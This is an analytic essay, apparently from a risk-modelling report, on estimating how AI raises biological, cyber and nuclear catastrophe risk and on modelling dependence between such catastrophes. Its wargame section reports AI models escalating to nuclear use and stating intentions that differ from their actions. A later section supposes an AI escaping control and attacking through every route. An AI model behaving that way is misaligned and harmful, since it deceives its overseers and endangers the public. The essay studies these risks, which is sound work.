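AI companies run their own assessments before releasing models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial in which ten novices used the company's Beam model to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model. The company found no significant difference and concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Because the trial had no group without AI, it shows at most that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers. This is useful for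 deciding whether to release Beam, but not for estimating the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it. Each model in a long series could pass this test while their combined risk gradually rose.

### Cyber risk models

For cyber risk, the most detailed estimates come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

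expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose, hypothetically, that AI increases the number of attackers by 50%, the attempts each one makes by 20%, the chance of success by 30% and the damage by 10%. Expected harm rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.1, or about 2.6, although no single factor doubles. Because the factors multiply, the researchers use logarithms to divide the increase among them. The extra attackers account for 43% of it (log 1.5 / log 2.57), the higher success rate for 28%, the extra attempts for 19% and the greater damage for 10%.

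Splitting the effect this way helps an analyst choose a countermeasure. Better network defences, for instance, lower the chance of success but do not directly reduce the number of attackers. No factor was consistently the most important across the nine models, although the number of attempts per attacker never ranked first.

The researchers compared a baseline of little or no AI with two scenarios, one using the best systems of October 2025 and the other using an AI that could do every task in two sets of hacking tests. With the 2025 systems, expected harm rose in seven of the nine models and fell in the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute the falls partly to estimates that AI tools would hinder attackers and partly to a quirk in how those estimates treated uncertainty. The falls are therefore weak evidence that AI makes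 these attacks less harmful. Expected harm rose again with the more capable AI. Systems have advanced so much since October 2025 that this second scenario probably reflects the present better.

The source of the numbers is a bigger concern. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine accepted, and they estimated AI's effect for only one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. When the researchers tried both methods on the ransomware model, the simulated experts agreed closely with the humans about probabilities. But the simulated experts gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, and the two methods' estimates of the total increase could differ more than tenfold. The researchers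 advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The results also leave out much of what defenders might do with AI. The researchers predict that successful attacks will increase if defences do not improve, which describes only the gross effect. Calculating the net effect would require an estimate of how AI changes patching, detection and recovery over the same period.

### How far ordinary losses are from catastrophe

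The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* cites nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. This total includes crimes committed without AI, so the rise does not measure AI's effect.

In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of AI experts to forecast the same total under different assumptions about AI progress. The median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid, a ratio of 1.52. The slow scenario still includes AI that is a capable assistant to human workers, so the ratio understates the difference between rapid progress and no AI at all.

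Even the highest of these sums is below the threshold quoted in Axios, $100 billion in damage or a million deaths. The FBI's $21 billion and the $70 billion forecast are also totals for a year of separate crimes, whereas a catastrophe would have to do its damage in one event. At the conversion rate used for the ledger, a cyber event would have to cause more than $8 trillion in damage to be as bad as a million deaths, about 400 times the FBI's total.

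Multiplying the probability of a cyber catastrophe by 1.52 would therefore be a mistake. Many of the panel's forecasters expected AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to drive the losses. Better deception could help an intruder get into a power company, but it does not help them keep the power off for weeks.

Even if AI affected small and large attacks in the same way, the ratio for average losses could differ from the ratio for catastrophes. Suppose the chance that an attack causes more than x dollars of damage is proportional to 1/x^a, a common pattern for disasters. If AI doubles the damage from every attack, average losses double, but the chance of exceeding a fixed threshold rises by a factor of 2^a, which is 2.8 if a is 1.5 and 5.7 if a is 2.5. If AI instead doubles the number of attacks without changing their size, both ratios are two. An analyst therefore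 needs to know whether AI changes the number of attacks or their size before using loss data to estimate its effect on the risk of catastrophe.

The two models of attacks that disrupt infrastructure come closest to the event in the ledger. As AI improved from its October 2025 level to completing all the tests, the estimated number of attackers targeting large infrastructure rose sharply, but successful attacks on large targets increased less than those on small ones. The simulated experts repeatedly said that AI at the time could not help much with sophisticated intrusions, and that an AI able to complete all the tests probably could. This is some reason to expect the ratio for severe attacks to start near one and then climb quickly, but the models do not estimate how often an attack on a large target would become a national catastrophe.

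### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can't run trials of nuclear war, so several have put AI models in charge of imaginary countries. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 games. Each turn, the two models in a game privately chose actions from a list running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also announced an intention, which did not have to match its action. The game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent accidents.

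| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

No model chose a concession, however badly it was losing. The percentages for all-out war appear to represent three cases, and Payne reports that the accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's cases.

These results are alarming if governments intend to let such models make decisions, but they do not provide a risk ratio. No human players faced the same crises, so we cannot tell whether people would have used nuclear weapons in 20% of the games or 80%. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated US–China crisis, but he argues that simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

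The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. With a gap that large, the average over 21 games mostly reflects how many of them had deadlines. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports on a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and argues that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. It could carry over to advice in a real crisis if it comes from the models' training, but may not if it comes from the way researchers write the game.

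The simulations also start with a crisis already under way and a model in command. Estimating the probability of nuclear war also requires estimating how likely a crisis is and how much influence AI would have in it. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which describes a test of how models answer questions about nuclear policy, notes that seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have said, in some form, that people will keep control over any decision to use them. AI is more likely to affect those decisions through the information and advice that leaders receive. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could do this by amplifying leaders' blind spots, overwhelming them with information and speeding up a crisis. An experiment could measure that effect by having people play through a crisis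 with and without an AI adviser.

Real incidents are also hard to turn into a ratio. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports on a recent confrontation between the two nuclear powers. Estimating AI's effect from near-misses requires knowing how often they happened before AI, and historians disagree on that, so one more incident cannot show whether the rate has changed. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) collects six lists of close calls, with rates ranging from one every two years to one every 24 years.

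### What nuclear experts' forecasts imply

Williams and colleagues also surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The published results include no forecast for a world without AI, so no study gives a usable ratio for AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war.

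The survey does allow a rough lower bound on the ratio between the risk with AI and the risk without it. The median expert thought that adopting a policy called "AI risk assessment" would multiply the risk by 0.8. If the policy worked only by reducing dangers from AI, those dangers must make up at least 20% of the risk, and the ratio would be at least 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. The superforecasters' median of 0.93 gives a ratio of at least 1.08. The bound fails if the policy would also help in other ways, such as by building trust between rivals. The answers also date from 2024.

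Another approach is to build the ratio from separate channels. The median expert gave a 5% chance of armed conflict between Russia and the United States by 2030, and said that it would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 3.1. Starting from an overall risk of 5%, that means 15.5% with such a conflict and about 4.4% without one. If AI doubled the chance of the conflict to 10%, the overall risk would become

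0.1 × 15.5% + 0.9 × 4.4% ≈ 5.5%,

a ratio of about 1.1. AI would have to make several kinds of conflict more likely, or make each one more dangerous, to double the nuclear risk.

The same method can show which channels experts consider weak. The median respondent would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect, which is one of the main ways AI is supposed to undermine deterrence. Some respondents thought it would matter, but they disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the risk. An analyst who gives this channel a large effect therefore disagrees with the typical expert and should explain why.

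### Comparing the evidence

| Risk | Range of estimates | Type of evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Success in the laboratory: 0.8 to 1.4 times as likely with mid-2025 models. Outbreak risk: about 2 to 5 times higher under stated future capabilities | Randomised trial with novices; expert forecasts | No large laboratory trial of current models, or of trained biologists |
| Cyber | Reported losses about 1.5 times higher with rapid AI progress than with slow. Expected harm higher in seven of nine attack models | Expert forecasts; risk models that rely mainly on simulated experts | No estimate for catastrophic attacks, or for the net effect after better defence |
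| Nuclear | No usable ratio. A forecast about one policy suggests at least 1.1 to 1.25 | Games between AI models; indirect expert forecasts | No comparison of human decisions with and without AI |

These figures need adjusting before an analyst can use them together, because the biological forecasts concern 100,000 deaths in a single year and the nuclear forecasts concern 10 million deaths over about two decades. At a constant rate, the biological figure of 0.3% a year is 3.0% over a decade, and the nuclear experts' 5% before 2045 is about 2.4%. The epidemic figure is higher, but its death threshold is 100 times lower. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an epidemic half as likely, the 3.0% falls to about 0.7% at 10 million deaths. If each makes it a tenth as likely, it falls to 0.03%. Either adjustment reverses the order of the two risks, and there is little evidence on which is closer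 to the truth.

Ratios between risk estimates, like the probabilities themselves, depend on the period and the AI condition. The 2026 panel also forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity. The median expert's figure by 2030 was 0.08% under slow AI progress and 1% under rapid progress, a ratio of more than 12. The figures by 2100 were 2% and 10%, a ratio of five.

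That survey held the threshold and the AI scenarios fixed, but it did not separate biological, cyber and nuclear catastrophes. An analyst could ask one panel about all three, using the same threshold, the same decade and the AI states already defined for the model. The panel's answers would still be judgements, but they would be comparable across the three risks.

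## Choosing a model of how the risks depend on AI

Suppose a panel has estimated the probability of each catastrophe in each AI state, using one threshold and one decade throughout. These invented answers will serve for most of what follows:

| Catastrophe | If AI is contained (probability 0.8) | If AI is hazardous (probability 0.2) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 1% | 6% | 2.0% |
| Cyber | 2% | 12% | 4.0% |
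| Nuclear | 1% | 4% | 1.6% |

The last column shows the marginal probabilities. For the biological row, the marginal probability is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.0%. The probability that at least one catastrophe occurs in the decade, or that two or three do, depends on the model of dependence as well as on these figures.

### Independence, and independence within each AI state

The simplest choice is to treat the catastrophes as independent. The chance of a decade without any of them is then 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.984, or 92.57%, so the chance of at least one is 7.43%. Under this assumption, news of a cyber catastrophe would be no reason to raise the estimated chance of the other two.

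Conditional independence given the AI state is a weaker assumption. The analyst repeats the calculation for each state and then averages:

- Contained: 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 3.95%
- Hazardous: 1 − 0.94 × 0.88 × 0.96 = 20.59%
- Overall: 0.8 × 3.95% + 0.2 × 20.59% = 7.28%

The chance of at least one catastrophe has gone down slightly, from 7.43% to 7.28%. Counts over 100,000 decades, rounded to whole numbers, make the reason easier to see.

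| Catastrophes in the decade | Independence | Two AI states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92,575 | 92,722 |
| One | 7,252 | 6,962 |
| Two | 172 | 310 |
| Three | 1 | 6 |

Both columns contain about 7,600 catastrophes because the marginal probabilities are the same. In the two-state model, more of them fall in the same decades, which leaves more decades with none. The chance of at least two in a decade rises from 0.17% to 0.32%. The chance of all three rises from 0.0013% to 0.0059%, or by a factor of about 4.6.

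The factor of 4.6 arises because each catastrophe is evidence that AI is in the hazardous state. Before any catastrophe, the probability of that state is 20%. A biological catastrophe raises it to 60%, because the hazardous state contributes 1.2 percentage points of the 2.0% chance of such a catastrophe. The chance of a cyber catastrophe is then 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 2%, or 8%, twice its usual value. If both have happened, the probability of the hazardous state is 90%, and the chance of nuclear war is 3.7% instead of 1.6%, or 2.3 times as high. The combined factor is 2 × 2.3, or 4.6.

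For any two of the catastrophes there is a shortcut:

joint probability = product of the marginals + h(1 − h) × d₁ × d₂.

Here h is the probability of the hazardous state, and d₁ and d₂ are the amounts by which that state raises each risk. For biological and cyber catastrophes, the formula gives 0.08% + 0.2 × 0.8 × 5% × 10%, or 0.16%. The second term is zero if AI has no effect on one of the risks. It is also zero if AI is certain to be hazardous (h = 1), in which case the catastrophes are independent but far more probable. The correlation in this model comes from uncertainty about which state will occur, so a weak correlation is not evidence that AI is safe.

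Conditional independence fails when something else links the catastrophes within a state. This happens if one catastrophe can trigger another, or if "hazardous" is defined so broadly that it covers decades with very different dangers.

### "Any" versus "all"

Dependence lowers the headline figure for total catastrophic risk because a decade counts as bad whether one catastrophe happens or several. By contrast, nuclear engineers worry about shared causes because a reactor loses cooling only if all its backup pumps fail, and shared causes make that much more likely.

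Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves a general version of this. Li studies AI agents that handle a security alert in stages, first classifying the network traffic and then identifying the attack. The chain fails if any stage fails, so more alerts are handled correctly when the stages tend to fail on the same ones. The same dependence would make a redundant system, which needs only one working part, more likely to fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the extreme case for redundancy. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and always fail together, give no more protection than one. If they failed independently, all ten would fail once in ten billion times.

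AI still raises the total risk. If AI were certain to stay contained, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 3.95%. The possibility of hazardous AI raises it to 7.28% by raising the marginal probabilities. If the risks were independent with the same marginal probabilities, the total would be only about 0.15 percentage points higher. Because the correlation slightly lowers the total, it can't be a reason to think the total is higher than people believe. The total may well be higher, but the reason would have to be that people's figures for the separate risks leave out some of AI's effect.

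### How wrong can the dependence be?

Even without a model of dependence, the three marginal probabilities limit the chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade to between 4.0% and 7.6%. The chance equals 4.0%, the probability of a cyber catastrophe, if biological and nuclear catastrophes happen only in decades that also have a cyber catastrophe. It equals 7.6%, the sum of the three probabilities, if no two catastrophes happen in the same decade. If hazardous AI raises all three risks and nothing else links them, the chance is at most 7.43%, the figure for independent risks.

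So an analyst who picks the worst possible model of dependence gets the chance of at least one catastrophe wrong by a factor of less than two. But the chance of all three could be anything from zero to 1.6%, and the upper limit is 1,250 times the figure under independence. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that dependence invalidates approaches that add up the probabilities of separate failures. That is too strong for the chance of at least one catastrophe, because adding the three rows gives 7.6%, which is close to 7.28% and errs on the side of caution. It is right for any question about catastrophes that coincide, because the sum gives no information about them.

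Li proves that pairwise probabilities cannot determine the overall risk when there are three or more events, so it is not enough to ask experts how likely, for example, a biological and a cyber catastrophe are to occur in the same decade. In the two-state example, the pairs have joint probabilities of 0.16%, 0.112% and 0.056%. These figures are consistent with all three catastrophes never occurring in the same decade, and also with all three doing so in 0.056% of decades, nearly ten times the model's figure.

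Li also warns against correcting for overlap by subtracting the joint probability of every pair from the sum. Here that gives 7.6% − 0.328%, or 7.272%, slightly below the true 7.278%. The gap is trivial with these numbers, but the result is always a lower bound, so reporting it as a ceiling would be a mistake. Subtracting only enough pairs to connect the three events without forming a loop does give a valid ceiling, which is 7.328% using the two largest pairs.

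### A shared shock

The beta factor is a *shared-shock* model, in which one event makes everything in the group fail at once. For catastrophes, the shock might be an AI system that escapes control and attacks through every route open to it. The analyst gives that event its own probability and treats the rest of each risk as independent.

A shock with a probability of about 0.085% makes biological and cyber catastrophes coincide in 0.16% of decades, as in the two-state model. The chance of at least one catastrophe is almost unchanged, at 7.27%. But every shock causes all three catastrophes, so the chance of all three rises to 0.086%, more than 14 times the two-state figure.

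A shared shock suits a single event that would cause every catastrophe, but it suits misuse badly. If a developer releases an AI model without working safeguards, attacks of every kind become easier, but most decades with such a model might still pass without a catastrophe. In the invented example, no catastrophe occurs about 79% of the time even in the hazardous state. Fitting a shared shock to misuse overstates the probability of all three catastrophes. When the probability of each pair occurring together is held fixed, as it is here, it also understates the probability of exactly two.

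The two models can also be combined. An analyst who thinks AI might escape control could keep the two states and add a small shock within the hazardous one.

### A Bayesian network

The two-state model is a small Bayesian network, with one box for the AI state and an arrow from it to each catastrophe. A larger network can include rivalry between great powers, or an arrow from intrusions into nuclear systems to nuclear war. Using such a network means assuming that the arrows are right and that no omitted factor links the boxes.

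A useful addition would let AI be hazardous in one field but not in another. For example, a developer's filters might block requests about pathogens but miss requests about hacking. The general dependency model that Ma and colleagues reviewed for the NRC has a parameter for this, the *coupling strength*, which is the probability that a dangerous condition affecting one component also affects the others. It ranges from 0, where each component faces the condition separately, to 1, where they all face it together.

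Suppose the coupling strength is 0.5 and AI has a 20% chance of being hazardous in each field. Half of that 20% comes from a shared condition that makes AI hazardous in both biology and cybersecurity in 10% of decades. In the other 90%, each field has its own 1 in 9 chance of being in the hazardous state, which brings its total to 20%. The two catastrophes then coincide in about 0.12% of decades, compared with 0.08% under independence and 0.16% when both fields share a single state. The probability of each catastrophe is the same in all three cases. A single AI state therefore assumes the strongest coupling, so an analyst who uses one should have a reason to think that the same failure would make AI hazardous in every field.

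Jackson and colleagues see two main advantages in Bayesian networks. The networks make the causal structure explicit, and analysts can revise them as evidence arrives from tests or incidents. The 20%, 60% and 90% in the two-state example are revisions of this kind. Jackson and colleagues also note that large networks are hard to compute and that experts find it difficult to give well-calibrated numbers for them. Touzet and colleagues add that the diagram is itself a strong assumption that may be impossible to check fully.

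Even the two-state model takes seven numbers, as many as an analyst would need to give a probability for every possible combination of the three catastrophes. Its advantage is that people can estimate its numbers. A biosecurity expert may have a view on the chance of an engineered pandemic if anyone can download a dangerous model, whereas hardly anybody has a view on the chance of a decade with a pandemic and a nuclear war but no cyber catastrophe.

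### A copula

A *copula* is a function that combines the separate probabilities of events into a joint probability. *A Game of Competition for Risk* (2023), a game theory paper, uses a common version to correlate two players' risks of failure. In this version, each event has a hidden score that follows a bell curve, and it happens if the score falls below a cut-off. The cut-off sets the event's separate probability, and the correlation between the scores controls how often the events coincide.

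For a biological catastrophe with a probability of 2%, the cut-off is 2.05 standard deviations below the average. For a cyber catastrophe at 4%, it is 1.75 below. If the scores are uncorrelated, both events happen in 0.08% of decades. A correlation of about 0.15 doubles that to 0.16%, the same as in the two-state model.

The 0.15 is the correlation between the hidden scores. The correlation between the catastrophes themselves, coded as 1 if they happen and 0 if they don't, is only about 0.03, since in most decades neither happens under any model. An analyst who took 0.15 from a study that used scores and applied it directly to the events would get a joint probability of 0.49%, three times too high.

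The choice of copula also affects how closely very rare events are linked. In the bell-curve version, the link weakens as events become rarer. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, if two events each have a 1 in 100 chance, the other has a 13% chance once one has happened. For two events at 1 in 1,000, that figure falls to about 5%. With a shared shock that supplies a tenth of each event's probability, it stays between 10% and 11% in both cases. There are no data on catastrophes that could show which pattern is right, and Touzet and colleagues list the difficulty of picking a suitable copula among the method's main drawbacks.

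A more basic limitation is that copulas describe statistical dependence without assuming any cause. Touzet and colleagues present this as a strength, and it is one when an analyst has plenty of data on how things vary together but little idea why. For AI, the situation is closer to the reverse, with little data but some idea of the causes. A copula, like the shopkeeper's attendance book, doesn't show whether the cause was snow or a shared car. Because it doesn't include the state of AI as a variable, it can't be used to predict what would happen if governments kept AI contained.

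With the marginals held fixed, the shared-shock model matches the two-state model on the biological and cyber pair, while the copula matches it on all three pairs of risks.

| Model | At least one | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two ever share a decade | 7.60% | 0% | 0% |
| Independence | 7.43% | 0.17% | 0.0013% |
| Two AI states | 7.28% | 0.32% | 0.0059% |
| Bell-curve copula | 7.28% | 0.31% | 0.007% |
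| Shared shock | 7.27% | 0.25% | 0.086% |
| As much overlap as possible | 4.00% | 2.00% | 1.60% |

If only the chance of at least one catastrophe matters, the four models in the middle are interchangeable, and effort is better spent on the marginals. For the chance of several catastrophes coinciding, the two-state model is the best place to start, because each of its numbers corresponds to something experts can debate. The analyst can then add boxes for specific reasons, such as a known cascade. A copula is more useful for representing leftover dependence that nobody can explain.

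### Ord on combining risks

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* show how little the model of dependence affects the total risk. Besides AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, his table, discussed in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, gives 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity, 1 in 50 for other such risks, and 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and other environmental damage. Including the first three, the estimates sum to about 19%. If the risks were independent, the total would be 17.8%. Ord's own total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%.

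Positive dependence would push it in that direction, but a gap of one point is weak evidence, because Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. According to the article, Ord doesn't define "unaligned AI" precisely, so it is unclear whether the AI row covers misuse, or AI that destabilises nuclear deterrence. If it does, some of the overlap may be double counting.

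Ord also concludes that large risks are disproportionately important compared with small ones, especially if the risks are correlated. For example, independent risks of 10% and 20% give a total risk of 28%. Eliminating the smaller one cuts the total by eight percentage points and eliminating the larger one cuts it by 18, which is 2.25 times as much although the larger risk is only twice the size. If the smaller catastrophe could happen only in worlds where the larger one also happened, eliminating the smaller risk would not reduce the total.

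The effect nearly disappears when every risk is small. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths accept this in an online discussion of their paper, and note that Ord makes the same point in an appendix. Another participant argued that even 10% is small enough. In the two-state example, cyber risk is twice biological risk. Eliminating it would lower the total 2.09 times as much as eliminating biological risk would, which is close enough to twice that anyone setting priorities could ignore the difference.

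### When dependence changes the expected harm

Suppose each catastrophe would kill 50 million people, even if another happened in the same decade. Expected deaths are then 7.6% of 50 million, or 3.8 million, under any model of dependence, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the parts are correlated (*linearity of expectation*). Moving two catastrophes into the same decade makes that decade worse and another decade better by the same amount.

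Losses often won't simply add up, because one catastrophe can cripple recovery from another. A country whose power grid is down can't run its hospitals or make vaccines. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may serve both to prevent catastrophes and to recover from them, so losing them harms both. Suppose that a single catastrophe still kills 50 million people but a decade with two or more kills a billion. Expected deaths are then about 5.4 million under independence and 6.6 million in the two-state model, an increase of 24%, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower in the two-state model.

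The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *compound existential risk* explains that events can together create an existential risk even if none of them is existential alone. Adding up the existential risk from each event separately would miss this combined risk, however carefully the analyst estimates each one.

Dependence can also reduce the expected harm. If one catastrophe has destroyed humanity's long-term potential, a second can do little further harm. The EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explains that people can compare existential risks by probability alone because the outcomes are usually about equally bad, although it makes an exception for futures with vast suffering. If every catastrophe in the example were existential and equally bad, the expected loss would be proportional to the chance of at least one, and the two-state model would lower both by about 2%.

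The threshold in the ledger largely determines which of these cases applies. If it is set at a million deaths, the world could recover from many of the catastrophes that qualify, so compounding is the main concern. To include compounding, an analyst has to estimate a separate loss for each combination of catastrophes, allowing for the time between them.

### An AI state that lasts for years

So far we have treated each decade as a single unit. Many estimates are yearly, and converting them to a figure for the decade involves another assumption about dependence, between one year and the next.

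A single type of catastrophe might have a yearly probability of 0.5% if AI is contained and 5% if it is hazardous. If the hazardous state again has a probability of 0.2, the average yearly risk is 1.4%. If the AI state were drawn independently each year, the risk over ten years would be 1 − 0.986¹⁰, or 13.2%.

A hazardous state is more likely to last, since nobody can recall published weights. Nuclear analysts meet the same problem on a smaller scale: Ma and colleagues give the example of a plant model that covers 24 hours at a time, while the condition that causes failures persists for 100 days. If the AI state holds for the whole decade, the calculation has to average over states at the end instead of every year:

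- Contained: 1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9%
- Hazardous: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%
- Overall: 0.8 × 4.9% + 0.2 × 40.1% = 11.9%

As before, a lasting state concentrates the catastrophes in the hazardous decades, so the chance of at least one falls while the chance of two or more rises from 0.8% to 1.8%.

Because the state lasts, what happens in one year also changes the estimated risk for later years. If a catastrophe happens in the first year, the probability that AI is hazardous rises from 20% to 71%, and the risk for the following year rises from 1.4% to 3.7%. If the years were independent, that risk would stay at 1.4%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that AI is contained, lowering the probability of the hazardous state to about 14%.

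Both calculations assume that the danger is present from the first day. If AI instead starts the decade contained and has a 20% chance of becoming permanently hazardous during it, with the same chance of switching each year, the ten-year risk is about 9.2%. The gap between 9.2% and 11.9% is much larger than the gap between independence and the two-state model in the first example. A panel that estimates a 20% chance of "hazardous AI this decade" therefore needs to say whether it means that AI is hazardous for the whole decade or that it becomes hazardous by the end of it.

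## Putting numbers on the dependence and testing the result

There is no record of joint biological, cyber and nuclear catastrophes, so analysts have to estimate the dependence between them from indirect evidence. One source is whether AI's abilities in different fields rise together, since a single model could then contribute to several catastrophes. Another is expert judgement about how likely one catastrophe would be if another had happened.

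### Do AI's abilities rise together?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

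*Factor analysis* looks for a few hidden scores that would account for the pattern in many visible ones. Using a closely related method, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one general score captures about half the variation between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor captures 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The percentages aren't comparable, because the tests and methods differ, but a single factor dominates in both. Researchers agree less on how many smaller factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three factors and another that found only one, and argues that such results conflict partly because the tests cover too few kinds of ability.

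Some of the correlation arises simply because newer AI models beat older ones at almost everything. Similarly, the heights of two unrelated children correlate strongly as they grow, but one being tall for her age doesn't suggest that the other is tall for his. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Adjusting every benchmark for release date cut that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to +33 percentage points, so the adjustment may have made no real difference.

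Another way to remove the trend is to compare only models of the same generation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The drop might mean that AI is becoming more specialised, but the later group contains only four models, which is too few to establish anything.

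Only uncertainty about the AI state makes the catastrophes dependent, so a trend that everyone expects adds no dependence. Surprises add dependence if they are shared, for example if AI that gets good at hacking sooner than expected also gets good at biology sooner than expected.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes fast progress in both cyber and biology. The length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubled about every eight months, and models passed the institute's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024. But two upward trends don't show whether an unexpected jump in one field tends to come with a jump in the other. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates the size of one such jump in cyber ability, putting Claude Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of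 three to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks behind that estimate test whether a model can exploit software flaws. Epoch AI's general index would have been a poor guide to this jump because, as *Domain-specific ECI* explains, it contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a cyber index. A similar index for biology would help to show whether the two fields jump together.

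*Safetywashing* (2024) gives the most direct figures for hazardous knowledge. Models' scores on multiple-choice questions correlated with their general capability at 0.875 for biosecurity and 0.86 for cybersecurity. If both figures describe the same models, the correlation between the biosecurity and cybersecurity scores must be at least 0.5. The models differed widely in general capability, though, so these figures have the same problem with trends.

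The reason scores move together also matters, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on every task, so anything that improves a model improves it at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and rise together only because developers pay to improve all of them. Epoch AI found a second, smaller component on which Anthropic's Claude models scored high. These models were good at using computers but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI treats as slight evidence for the contingent world. If the contingent view is right, developers could make a model better at programming without making it better at dangerous biology, and cyber and biological risks would be less tightly coupled than the scores suggest.

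Even perfectly correlated scores would not prove that disasters are correlated. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the questions about dangerous subjects, warns that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon. An attacker also needs access to the model and has to get it to help. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general capability and their safety, so a capability score is a poor predictor of how safely a model will behave. The benchmarks are even less useful for estimating nuclear risk, which depends largely on where governments install AI and how much they trust it.

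The evidence therefore supports a fairly strong link between AI's knowledge of biology and its knowledge of hacking, but provides almost no information about nuclear war. More precision might not be worth the effort. In the earlier example, cutting the coupling strength from 1 to 0.5 only reduced the chance of both a biological and a cyber catastrophe from 0.16% to 0.12%.

### Asking experts for conditional probabilities

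An analyst can also ask experts directly: "If a cyber catastrophe happened this decade, how likely would a biological one be in the same decade?" In the two-state example, the correct answer is 4%, twice the usual 2%. Many experts would probably answer 2%, reasoning that cyberattacks don't cause pandemics, but that only rules out a cascade, not a common cause.

A known bias makes this mistake more likely. In *Causal Schemas in Judgments Under Uncertainty* (1980), Tversky and Kahneman showed that people tend to give more weight to reasoning from cause to effect than to equally strong reasoning from effect to cause. Getting from a cyber catastrophe to a biological one requires reasoning backwards to the state of AI and then forwards again. Asking about each step separately helps. The expert first estimates how likely it is that AI is hazardous, given the cyber catastrophe (60% in the example),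 and then how likely a biological catastrophe is in each AI state. The analyst can then calculate the probability of a biological catastrophe given the cyber one as 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 1% = 4%.

Experts can also overestimate how likely events are to coincide, especially when the events make a good story. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times higher, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. A vivid scenario in which terrorists use the same AI model to release a virus and shut down the hospitals could inflate experts'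 estimates in a similar way.

Some errors show up in the arithmetic. The joint probability has to be the same whichever event comes first:

P(cyber) × P(biological, given cyber) = P(biological) × P(cyber, given biological).

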